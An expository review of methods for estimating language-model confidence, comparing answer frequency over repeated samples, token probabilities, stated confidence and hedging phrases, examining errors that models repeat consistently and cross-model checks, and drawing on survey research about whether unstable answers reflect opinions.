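Measuring confidence by repeating a question takes more computation than reading the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer or asking the model to rate its confidence.

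Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, using up to 20 open-weight models, seven sets of science and mathematics questions, and 685,000 responses. The models reasoned at length before answering, averaging 2,403 tokens per response on GPQA. Müller and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt and applied every method to the same responses, so chance differences between samples couldn't explain the results.

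Answer frequency was the only measure that tracked accuracy well across models and question sets. Models mostly stated high confidence percentages, and in instruction-tuned models (those trained further to follow instructions) these percentages had no relation to accuracy. The gpt-oss models did somewhat better on the hardest questions. Another method, P(True), has the model label its own answer true or false and uses the probability of "true" as the confidence score. Many models gave nearly every answer a score close to 1.

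A fourth method gave nearly every long answer a score close to 0, because it multiplies together the confidence values of all the tokens. Even if each value were 0.999, the product over 2,403 tokens would be only about 0.09.

In the multiple-choice part of this test, the models judged each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, and frequency was the agreement among ten such judgements. This was easier than it sounds, because a model that rejected every option would be right three quarters of the time. The arithmetic questions had no options to reject, and frequency tracked accuracy there as well.

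Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) reached a different ranking in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*. They tested 23 versions of open models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, and asked for the letter of the answer without reasoning. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by answer frequency over ten samples, then hedging phrases such as "possibly", which they converted to probabilities using people's ratings. Stated percentages were the worst calibrated. The models tended to state multiples of five, and sometimes gave a confidence below 25%, although the most likely of four options should have at least a 25% chance of being correct.

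The two results can be reconciled by considering whether the model reasons before it answers. When it answers with just a single letter, its probabilities for the letters are the answer distribution. Ten samples can only estimate that distribution, with added noise and a bias towards overconfidence, so frequency is unlikely to do better than the probabilities themselves. When the model reasons first, the final letter depends on the reasoning. If the text says "so the answer must be B", the model will give B a probability near 1, even if half of its other attempts would have argued for C, which only repeated attempts can reveal.

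Token probabilities also did poorly when Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let five of the models write freely. Average token probability had an ECE of 0.537, slightly worse than the 0.490 for hedging phrases. Their AUROCs were 0.554 and 0.564 respectively, so neither measure distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than guessing. Terranova and colleagues did not test answer frequency in this setting.

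Calibration was also significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and differences in accuracy explained only part of the gap. A calibration result from English questions may therefore not hold for the same model in Hindi or Japanese.

### What a model's hedges and risk words mean

Hedging phrases could still be useful if each model used them in its own consistent way. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* with 13 models and 11 question sets. For each sentence in a response, they measured confidence as the share of other sampled responses that didn't contradict it. They then averaged these values for each hedge, such as "I think".

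Within one set of questions, a hedge predicted this confidence with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the same values to a different set, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Most models seemed to rank hedges consistently across tasks, largely because the position of "no hedge at all" was consistent. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. So "probably" from a model doesn't correspond to any fixed answer frequency. They compared hedges only with answer frequency, so their results don't show how often the hedged statements were true.

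A model can also choose the same wrong word every time. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models 100 numbers representing a forecast of an event such as a flood. The models chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the forecast was. Each task ran ten times.

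GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase on every repeat, giving it a perfect consistency score of 1.0. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no other model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The calibration score here measures whether stronger phrases go with larger numbers, not whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

GPT-5.4 probably did better than its score of 0.37 suggests. The score penalises models that leave some of the phrases unused, but even the widest forecast in the test had a standard deviation of only about 0.07, so "completely uncertain" was arguably never the right choice. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the phrases against the variance of the forecasts instead, GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57, still far below its consistency. Giving the models the exact summary statistics in place of the 100 numbers didn't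 help. The models consistently chose moderate phrases, and repeating the question would only confirm that tendency.

### How later training concentrates answers

A base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained to predict text, can have well-calibrated answer frequencies without anyone training it for that. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models are "remarkably calibrated" over the meanings of their sampled answers, and links this to the training objective. Roughly, if a model gave some kind of answer 80% of the time but that answer was right only 60% of the time, lowering its probability would improve the model's predictions, so training tends to remove the error.

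Later stages of training have other goals, such as following instructions or getting high ratings. Suppose a base model answers a question about a prize with one name 60% of the time and another 40%, and these frequencies match each name's chance of being right. A random reply is then right 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. If training rewards only right answers, the best policy is to give the more likely name every time. This raises accuracy to 60% without teaching the model anything new about prizes. It also raises that name's frequency from 60% to 100%, so a model that was perfectly calibrated is now overconfident by 40 percentage points.

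Lowering the temperature has much the same effect. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and found an average accuracy of 60.4% at a temperature of 0.7 and 61.4% at 0.175. Pinhanez and colleagues found that models repeat themselves much more at low temperatures. If frequency rises while accuracy stays the same, frequency can't match accuracy at both temperatures, so a calibration result applies only to the temperature where it was measured.

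Published comparisons of base and instruction-tuned models mostly fit this account. Müller and colleagues asked both kinds for a single-letter answer and found that many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one option, whatever the question. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same concentration, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which weigh several options in their written reasoning, spread the probability more widely. Pinhanez and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B show a similar change in answer frequency. At a temperature of 1, the instruction-tuned version met their nine-in-ten rule far more often than the base version, but was right less often when it did.

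Terranova and colleagues found that instruction tuning made both token probabilities and answer frequency worse calibrated but generally better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Both can happen because concentrating responses on fewer answers can raise every score without changing the order. But if every question gets ten identical replies, all the frequency scores are equal, and no later correction to them can recover the ranking.

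None of these comparisons proves that answers become more concentrated without any gain in knowledge. Instruction-tuned models may also understand the task better. Müller and colleagues had no access to the companies' training methods, so they describe their explanation as a hypothesis. Separating the two effects would require a controlled experiment that adds one stage of training at a time.

### Confidence in one response or in the model

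Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. Response calibration compares a confidence score with whether one particular response is right. Capability calibration compares the score with the model's expected accuracy on the question, which is the share of right answers it would give if asked infinitely many times.

The ideal confidence in a single response is 1 if the response is right and 0 if it is wrong, while the ideal score for the model's capability can also be anything in between. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, its ideal capability score is 0.7, but using 0.7 to predict whether each response is right gives an average squared error of (0.7 × 0.3²) + (0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.21.

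Yang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the confidence score for question *i* is *s*ᵢ and the expected accuracy is *μ*ᵢ, the expected squared error for a random response is

$$(s_i-\mu_i)^2+\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

The first term is the error in measuring capability. The second comes from the randomness of the model's responses, and no score that depends only on the question can reduce it.

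Such a score can still look impressive. Xia and colleagues included in their simulation a method that scored answers using only the question's exact difficulty. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, even though it gave right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

A repeat test without an answer key estimates the distribution of the model's answers, but doesn't directly measure either kind of confidence. When 80% of the replies are "Sugeno", the model's expected accuracy is 80% if that answer is right and at most 20% if it is wrong.

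Even when the top answer is perfectly calibrated, its frequency isn't a good estimate of capability. Suppose that, among questions where the top answer appears in 80% of replies, that answer is right 80% of the time. A random reply to one of these questions is then right at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The most it could be is 68%, if the remaining replies are always right whenever the top answer is wrong. The 80% accuracy applies to the majority answer, so a user who asks once, without knowing whether the reply is the majority answer, should expect it to be right about two thirds of the time.

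Yang and colleagues also tested answer frequency as a measure of capability. They estimated each model's expected accuracy from 100 responses per question, then compared it with the share of responses in a further sample that gave the most common answer. The table gives each model's average accuracy, followed by the average squared error when this share, with 20 repeats, is used to estimate expected accuracy.

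| Questions | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 2%, 0.114 | 3%, 0.152 | 4%, 0.052 |
| GPQA (hard science) | 44%, 0.208 | 50%, 0.149 | 67%, 0.101 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 49%, 0.105 | 60%, 0.124 | 65%, 0.141 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 70%, 0.103 | 79%, 0.089 | 84%, 0.063 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93%, 0.026 | 94%, 0.024 | 96%, 0.019 |

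Frequency was a good guide to correctness on school mathematics, where the most frequent answer was nearly always right, but a poor one on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, Olmo was hardly ever right, yet its most frequent answer typically made up around a third of its replies. Always reporting 2% confidence would have had an error of at most 0.019, about a sixth of the error from using the answer's frequency over 20 replies. On GPQA, Olmo's error of 0.208 was barely better than the 0.213 expected from picking a confidence score at random.

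More repeats usually reduced the error. Going from 5 to 20 cut Olmo's error on SimpleQA Verified from 0.161 to 0.114, but raised gpt-oss-20b's error on TriviaQA from 0.127 to 0.141. Yang and colleagues explain that when the most frequent answer is wrong, extra samples only make the estimate settle on a wrong value.

These results limit how widely Müller and colleagues' finding applies. Their questions were about science and mathematics, where models can often work out the answer, and did not include obscure facts like those in SimpleQA. The o1-preview result suggests that frequency can be well calibrated even on such facts, but the three small models in the table know far fewer of them. How likely an 80% majority answer is to be correct therefore depends on the model and the kind of question, and the only good way to find out is to test the model on a small set of labelled questions of the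 same kind.

Some measures of capability take less compute but have their own problems. Yang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict a model's expected accuracy from its internal activity before it writes anything. For Olmo on SimpleQA Verified, the probe's error was only 0.013. But a probe trained on GSM8K had an error of 0.604 on the same questions, so a probe needs training data similar to the questions it will be used on.

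They also asked the models how likely they were to answer each question correctly. For gpt-oss-20b, this stated confidence was among the best measures, which fits what Müller and colleagues observed about the same model family. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an error of 0.467 on SimpleQA Verified, worse than random numbers.

### A forum study with a near-perfect correlation

The most striking figure in favor of repeat tests is an R² of 0.995 between stability and accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It comes from an engineer's forum post, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, which covers 640 questions, four models and eight topics.

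The repeat test used half of the 640 questions. The author asked Gemini 3 Flash, Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast for the total playing time, in hours, of one season in each of eight sports leagues. The models could search the web, and each question went into a new conversation with memory off. The author had first left memory on, which made the answers artificially consistent. Each model answered each question five times in each of two runs, for 320 answers in total.

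The author then reduced each set of five answers to one point on a graph, leaving 64 points. Accuracy was 1 minus the average relative error of the five answers, and stability was 1 minus the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean. Across all 64 points, the R² between accuracy and stability was 0.94.

The other 320 questions, asked with web search off, were about the winning score in each league's final game in five different years. The author used them as a filter, dropping the points for which the model had refused to answer. This left 52 points and raised R² to 0.995. The R² between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was only 0.02.

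Much of the correlation between accuracy and stability is arithmetic, because both are calculated from the same five numbers. Suppose four answers are exactly right and the fifth is 15% too low. Average accuracy is then 97% and stability is 93%. If the fifth answer is 30% too low, they are 94% and 86%, and if it is 60% too low, they are 88% and 70%. These points lie almost on a straight line, whatever the model or topic. A few extreme points can also dominate an R². In this study, 93% of individual answers were more than 90% accurate, so most of the points were close together near the top, and a few poor ones determined the slope.

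The correlation is some evidence that the models did not usually repeat their mistakes. If they had, many answers would have been stable but inaccurate, and the correlation would not have held. Most errors on these questions were occasional departures from a right answer. The exceptions were mainly in the least-known leagues. For example, ChatGPT-5-mini consistently guessed too high for the Finnish women's basketball league.

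The filter removed such cases. The author developed it on the first half of the data and tested it on the second, where the largest error in predicted accuracy was 3.6 percentage points. The second half included a new model, Grok, but the leagues and the question were the same, so the test doesn't show that the line would hold for other topics. The author describes the work as exploratory and suitable for generating hypotheses.

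This doesn't justify trusting a single answer, because one answer has no spread and the line predicts only the average accuracy of five. In one group of five, Gemini gave an answer that was off by almost 30% while stating 90% confidence, and according to the paper, four repeats might have missed the problem. Low stability also doesn't show which of the five answers is wrong. A user who has all five could take the median, which is exactly right in each of the three made-up cases above.

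## Wrong answers that never change

Suppose a model answers "Yamasaki" in all five conversations. The mismatch rate is zero and the answer frequency is 1, just as they would be if it had answered "Sugeno" all five times. Fifty more unanimous repeats wouldn't help us distinguish the two cases.

Agreement between repeated answers makes scattered guessing less likely, but it can't change the ratio of fixed right answers to fixed wrong ones. If fixed right answers were nine times as common as fixed wrong ones before the test, that ratio is the same among the questions that pass it, however many repeats agree.

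### Where fixed errors come from

One likely source of these errors is a falsehood that is common in training text, because a model that learns to predict that text will give the falsehood a high probability. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, found some support for this by varying the prompts they gave to 16 older open models. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, most errors stayed the same across prompts. On Med-HALT, a medical benchmark where accuracy was similarly low, far more answers changed. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers shuffled the example questions in the prompt for TruthfulQA but the answer options for Med-HALT, and reordering options can change many answers by itself.

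A strong association can also override a detail in the question. One Med-HALT question describes a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline whatever the order of the options, although the drug has known risks in pregnancy and amoxicillin was safer. Tetracyclines are a standard treatment for Lyme disease in other adults, so the link between disease and drug may have outweighed the pregnancy. The base model made the same mistake at first but changed its answer when the options were reordered.

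A misread question can have the same effect. If a model takes "who presented the award" to mean "who received it", it may reason correctly from there and reach the same wrong name every time. An exact repeat keeps the wording that caused the misreading, but rewording the question might prevent it.

On multiple-choice questions, a model may also repeat a wrong answer because it tends to pick options in certain positions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, asked two models 48 questions from GPQA Diamond 50 times each, with the options in the original order and in two shuffled orders. The most common answer had the same content in every order on 56% of the questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1-mini. Repeating a question with its options in a fixed order would hide this effect of position.

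### How common they are, and which detectors miss them

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these mistakes self-consistent errors. For each question, they recorded a model's answer at a temperature of zero and then sampled 15 more at 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise. They tested five versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama models with 1 to 70 billion, using questions from SciQ (science) and TriviaQA.

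Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Large and small models may have made these self-consistent errors on different questions. A larger model may correct some of a smaller model's self-consistent errors but repeat the same wrong answer to questions on which the smaller model's answers varied.

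Faulty reference answers could also explain part of the trend. A good model will consistently give the right answer to such a question and be marked wrong, so these false errors don't disappear as models improve. Tan and colleagues checked their automatic grader by hand on 300 answers and disagreed with it on one, but that check mainly tests the grading, not the reference answers.

They then tested how well several detectors separated each kind of error from right answers. The table shows the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. The probes are small neural networks that take the model's internal activity as input.

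| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on SciQ | 0.92 | 0.79 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.46 is the most dramatic result but the least informative, because Tan and colleagues selected the second group for having no disagreement, and a detector that looks for disagreement has to fail on it. If every self-consistent error has zero entropy, it can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is then half the share of right answers that also have zero entropy. A value of 0.46 would show only that about 92% of the right answers were unanimous too, not how well the detector works.

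Selection probably also explains part of the drop for token probability, because a model that gives the same answer 16 times usually assigns it a high probability. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative because the errors weren't selected using those scores. Both did worse on self-consistent errors, which suggests that these errors really are harder to spot.

However, the models' internal activity contained some information about self-consistent errors that repeated answers could not reveal. Across four models and both sets of questions, probes of this activity scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on these errors when trained on the same kind of question.

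### Evidence from newer models

In a September 2026 audit, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues found similar errors in newer models. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 TriviaQA questions, then repeated each one three times. All three repeat answers matched the original on four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The repeated errors included a wrong name for a boxer and a wrong origin for the ambulance.

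These counts are too small to show much beyond the fact that such errors still occur. The 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 79% for four out of nine and from 3% to 65% for two out of eight, so the audit can't show which model has the larger problem. Three extra answers are also a weak test of whether an error never changes. If a model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, all three extra answers will repeat it about a third of the time.

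The audit is more useful as a warning about answer keys. Automatic scoring found 14 errors for DeepSeek and 12 for Sonnet. After checking these by hand, Meyer and colleagues marked four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's as correct, and dropped one disputed question for both models. About a third of the apparent errors were therefore doubtful or not errors. One reference answer listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, but the model's answer of eight was correct.

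Fixed errors seem to be much more common on hard questions. Ding analysed runs in which 18 students on a graduate course each asked GPT-4.1 a set of GPQA questions, 50 times per question. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in those cases the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The students hadn't recorded the exact model version, but a smaller rerun gave similar agreement and accuracy. Some of the 48% may reflect faulty reference answers, and a rule requiring all 50 answers to match would have flagged some of the rest.

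Mancoridis and Hitzig compared ten models on clinical cases in which physicians had confirmed mistakes by AI models. The models that agreed more with their own earlier output also tended to reproduce more of these mistakes. Here too, greater consistency did not mean greater reliability, although the study did not test exact repeats.

### Why the test catches a smaller share of errors as models improve

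If the trend Tan and colleagues reported continues, better models will make a repeat test look worse. Suppose an old model and a new one each answer 1,000 questions, and the test catches 90% of unstable errors and never flags a right answer. The numbers below are invented, and both models have the same number of errors that never change.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable errors | 200 | 20 |
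| Errors that never change | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the test catches | 180 | 18 |
| Share of all errors caught | 60% | 15% |
| Accuracy before the test | 70% | 88% |
| Accuracy of answers that pass | 85% | 90% |

An answer that passes the test is more trustworthy when it comes from the new model, but less of that reliability is due to the test. Accepting only answers that pass raises accuracy by about 15 percentage points for the old model and by less than two for the new one. Someone who remembers that the test used to catch most errors would overestimate how much it still helps.

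Letting a model reason before it answers can also make its wrong answers more likely to repeat. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off, sampling eight answers per problem. With reasoning on, the share of problems that a model got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. But two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. For the larger model on MATH-500, the probability of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

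The same pattern appeared in all ten comparisons. Althoubi could repeat nine of them using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, and the pattern held in all nine, so it doesn't just reflect a harder set of remaining problems. Still, wrong answers had only a 49% chance of matching, so asking again would expose many of these errors.

### Asking a different model

A second model may not share the first one's self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. On the rest, the second model was right, wrong in a different way or inconsistent, so comparing the two models' answers could have exposed the error. This figure comes from a single pair, and the second model was five times as large, so it probably knew more of the answers. A mismatch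 also doesn't show which model is wrong.

Tan and colleagues turned this into a detector by feeding the first model's answer into a second model and training a probe on the second model's internal activity. Combining the two models' probes raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on SciQ from 0.79 to 0.87. For Qwen2.5-7B, even second models with 3 billion parameters helped a little. When the second model was Qwen2.5-72B, the best combination gave no weight to the first model's probe, so that gain came from using a stronger model to judge the answer.

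This method needs access to the models' internals. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, developed a two-stage method that uses only text and needs less computation. The program samples ten answers from the first model and measures how much they disagree. It accepts the original answer if disagreement is low and rejects it if disagreement is high. If disagreement is in between, it samples ten answers from a second model and compares the two sets.

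With Llama-3-70B as the second model, checking every question improved the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.1. Checking only the questions in the middle range required 13.5% to 28% fewer checks and kept 95% of that gain. But a self-consistent error has very low disagreement, so the program can accept it without checking it with the second model.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) criticise the two-stage rule for this reason. They found that disagreement between models separated wrong answers from right ones best where the first model agreed with itself most. Even among the most self-consistent 5% of answers, models disagreed significantly more on the wrong ones. Two answers from each of five models also ranked errors better than ten answers from one model. If someone can check only a few answers with a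 second model, the unanimous ones are good candidates.

A second model can also check an answer without generating any new ones. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) runs the first model's answer through a second model and measures how improbable the words are under that model. On MMLU, this measure detected errors better than the first model's own uncertainty in 12 of 15 model pairs.

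### When the second model makes the same mistake

Different companies train their models on much of the same public text, so all of those models can repeat the same popular myth. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

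Ding also found that models from different companies share errors. On the 15 of 46 GPQA questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got wrong, they picked the same wrong option ten times, when their general preferences for certain letters would predict about five. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, but the one for Claude Opus 4.7 was not statistically significant. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models tend to agree more when they are both wrong, so this problem may grow as models improve.

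These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because the 87% covers only models that got the question wrong, while the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model got right. Multiple-choice questions also allow few wrong answers, whereas free-text answers to SciQ and TriviaQA questions can be wrong in many ways.

Even so, another model usually adds more information than another repeat. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. By the earlier formula for correlated repeats, three answers from one model are worth about 1.2 independent answers, and three from different models about 1.6. Even nine models were worth only 2.2 independent votes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), and all nine were wrong on 51 of about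 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems. The models may have given different wrong answers, so comparing their answers might still have revealed some of these errors.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability is

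$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim in 4% of cases. Gorbett and colleagues, using one type of probe, measured an average correlation of 0.36 within model families, which would raise that share to 9.8%. Choosing a second model from another family, where the average correlation was 0.26, would lower it to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but choosing a second model that accepts only 10% of false claims would lower it to 6.3%.

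In this example, a more accurate second model helps more than one from a different family. In Gorbett and colleagues' data on 15 open models, both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims when they came from different families, and 9.8% when they came from the same family. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

Some unchanging errors can be detected without a second model or an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. A model that answers yes to both must be wrong about one, even if it gives the same two answers every time. In 30% to 78% of cases where two models' written answers shared an error, both models had contradicted themselves in this way. These figures are corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes. The method can't detect the error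 when a model consistently gets both questions wrong, because the two answers don't contradict each other.

Looking up the answer in a reliable source adds evidence from outside the models. Ganesh and colleagues added Wikipedia passages to the prompts on two benchmarks, and the models made fewer errors overall. Many errors that had stayed the same however the prompt was worded also began to vary with the wording, because different wordings retrieved different passages. Those errors remained, but rewording the question and asking again could now detect them.

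## When a stable answer counts as a belief

Someone who has always believed that Toshiyuki Yamasaki won the Rosenblatt Award in 2010 would say so in every interview. A language model can give the same answer just as reliably, but repetition alone doesn't show whether the model believes it. Survey researchers have argued about a similar problem since the 1960s, because people change their answers so often that some may have no opinion to report.

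### Do people who change their answers have opinions?

The political scientist Philip Converse raised this possibility in 1964, using data from a panel of Americans who answered the same policy questions in several interviews about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin. Answers from the first interview also predicted answers in the third as well as answers from the second did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answers should have predicted less well.

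Converse concluded that most people either had opinions that never changed or had no opinion and chose almost at random. This two-group model fitted the data almost perfectly on a question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. By the same reasoning, if 13 in 20 people gave the same answer twice, about 70% of people would be guessing, because half of the guessers would match by luck. The model fitted other questions less well, and Converse allowed for a small third group who had really changed sides.

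Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, drew the opposite conclusion from Converse's data, using a model in which each answer is a person's true attitude plus an error caused by vague wording. As a simplified example, suppose the correlation between any two interviews is 0.4, however far apart they are. If attitudes drifted, the correlation would fall as the time between interviews grew. It doesn't, so the attitudes must be stable, and the errors must be what keeps the correlation down to 0.4. Achen attributed nearly all the inconsistency to the questions, and found only slight differences between people in how well they understood them.

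This model has a weakness: it assigns everyone a true attitude. Someone who answered by tossing a coin at every interview would count as having a perfectly stable attitude in the exact middle of the scale.

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, reject both accounts. They call "measurement error" little more than another name for unexplained variance, and they think most people who change their answers have conflicting views on the subject rather than none. In their theory, people hold a mix of considerations, which are reasons for favouring one side or the other, and answer by averaging the ones that come to mind. Which ones come to mind depends partly on chance and partly on what the person has recently been thinking about. If 80% of someone's considerations favour the liberal side, and only one comes to mind each time, that person will give the liberal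 answer 80% of the time and the other answer 20% of the time, even if the mix never changes.

One teacher in their study strongly supported more government spending in May because schools were in crisis. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher showed no sign of conflict in either interview.

For the study, interviewers spoke to 457 people in May 1987 and 360 in June, and asked them what came to mind when they thought about each issue. In the half of the sample who described their thoughts after answering, 87% to 96% of people whose remarks all favored the same side gave the same answer both times, depending on the issue. For people whose remarks were evenly balanced, the range was 50% to 59%, but these groups had only 7 to 11 members. Remarks from a single interview hardly predicted who would change their answer. A confident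 tone in one reply is therefore poor evidence that the next reply will match it.

The theory also explains how a person with mixed views can look decided. If five considerations come to mind instead of one, and each has an 80% chance of being liberal, the majority is liberal 94% of the time. Two such answers disagree only 11% of the time, compared with 32% when one consideration decides, even though the person's views are equally mixed in both cases.

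### People who know the odds still vary

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, argue that much of the variation in survey answers is human randomness. They asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with several similar questions in between. In an earlier study with this design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned noticing the repeat, so the design comes fairly close to a context reset. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23.0% of people changed their answer.

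In four experiments, improved wording made no significant difference to how often people changed their answers. Putting the same prompt before both versions of a question, so that the same considerations would come to mind each time, also had almost no effect. These results count against Achen's explanation and against Zaller and Feldman's, although they cover only a few kinds of vagueness and a few prompts.

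Their most useful experiments for the question of belief told people the odds. In one, respondents learned that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, and Candidate B a one in four chance. They then voted for four separate offices. Choosing A every time gives the best chance of a good result, but 45% of people didn't follow any such fixed rule. That share averaged 50.5% across eight experiments of this kind.

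Many of these people may have been probability matching, which means choosing each option about as often as it is likely to be the better one. If A is better with probability 0.7, matching picks the better option only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for always choosing A. Four votes for four offices aren't quite the same as four repeats of one question, and some people may have split their votes as a hedge. But ignorance of the odds can't explain the variation, because the researchers had told people the odds.

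### Why a mismatch rate can't decide between these accounts

By the mismatch formula, a rate of 23% could mean that each person favours one side and chooses it 87% of the time. It could also mean that 54% of people have fixed opinions and 46% answer at random, as in Converse's model. The table compares the two cases, assuming that equal numbers of people favour each side.

| | Everyone leans 87 to 13 | 54% fixed, 46% guessing |
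|---|---|---|
| Two answers differ | 23% | 23% |
| Three answers all match | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Ten answers all match | 24% | 54% |

With three answers per person, each possible pattern is as common in one population as in the other. So when opinion is evenly balanced, even a perfect fit to three interviews, like the one Converse found, can't rule out that each person merely leans toward one answer. Ten answers per person would easily distinguish the two populations, but people would remember the earlier interviews. A language model can be asked ten times in fresh contexts, without access to its earlier answers.

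In Pinhanez and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B met the nine-in-ten rule far less often as the temperature rose. If Converse's account applied to a model, the temperature would make little difference, because the model would either have a fixed answer to a question or guess evenly among a few options. On many questions, Llama-3-8B must instead have favored one answer only moderately.

Achen's account predicts that a model's answers will agree more when the question is clearer. For example, answers about the population of Cambridge should vary less if the question names the country. Zaller and Feldman's account predicts that the proportion of each answer will stay steady when the exact question is repeated, but shift when earlier text raises a new consideration. It also predicts that models will answer more consistently when they weigh more reasons first, as Faghih and colleagues found for Qwen-3,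 even if the mix of reasons stays the same.

Jenke and King's account applies trivially to a language model, because the software that runs the model adds randomness on purpose, whereas they had to discover the randomness in people. They also had Claude simulate 1,500 survey respondents with the same mix of backgrounds as their human respondents. The simulated respondents changed their answers much less often, but it would be odd to conclude that they had firmer political opinions than the real ones.

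### What a second guess adds

Edward Vul and Harold Pashler showed in *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008) that a changed answer can contain information. They asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second guess without warning, some people immediately and others three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess would have, and a second guess after three weeks helped about a third as much.

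Part of this benefit is guaranteed. If *a* and *b* are the guesses and *t* is the truth, then

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}-t\right)^2=\frac{(a-t)^2+(b-t)^2}{2}-\frac{(a-b)^2}{4}$$

The squared error of the average of two guesses is lower than the average of their squared errors, unless the guesses are identical. But it can be higher than the squared error of the first guess. If someone guesses 30 and then 50, and the truth is 20, the squared errors are 100 and 900, and the average guess of 40 has a squared error of 400.

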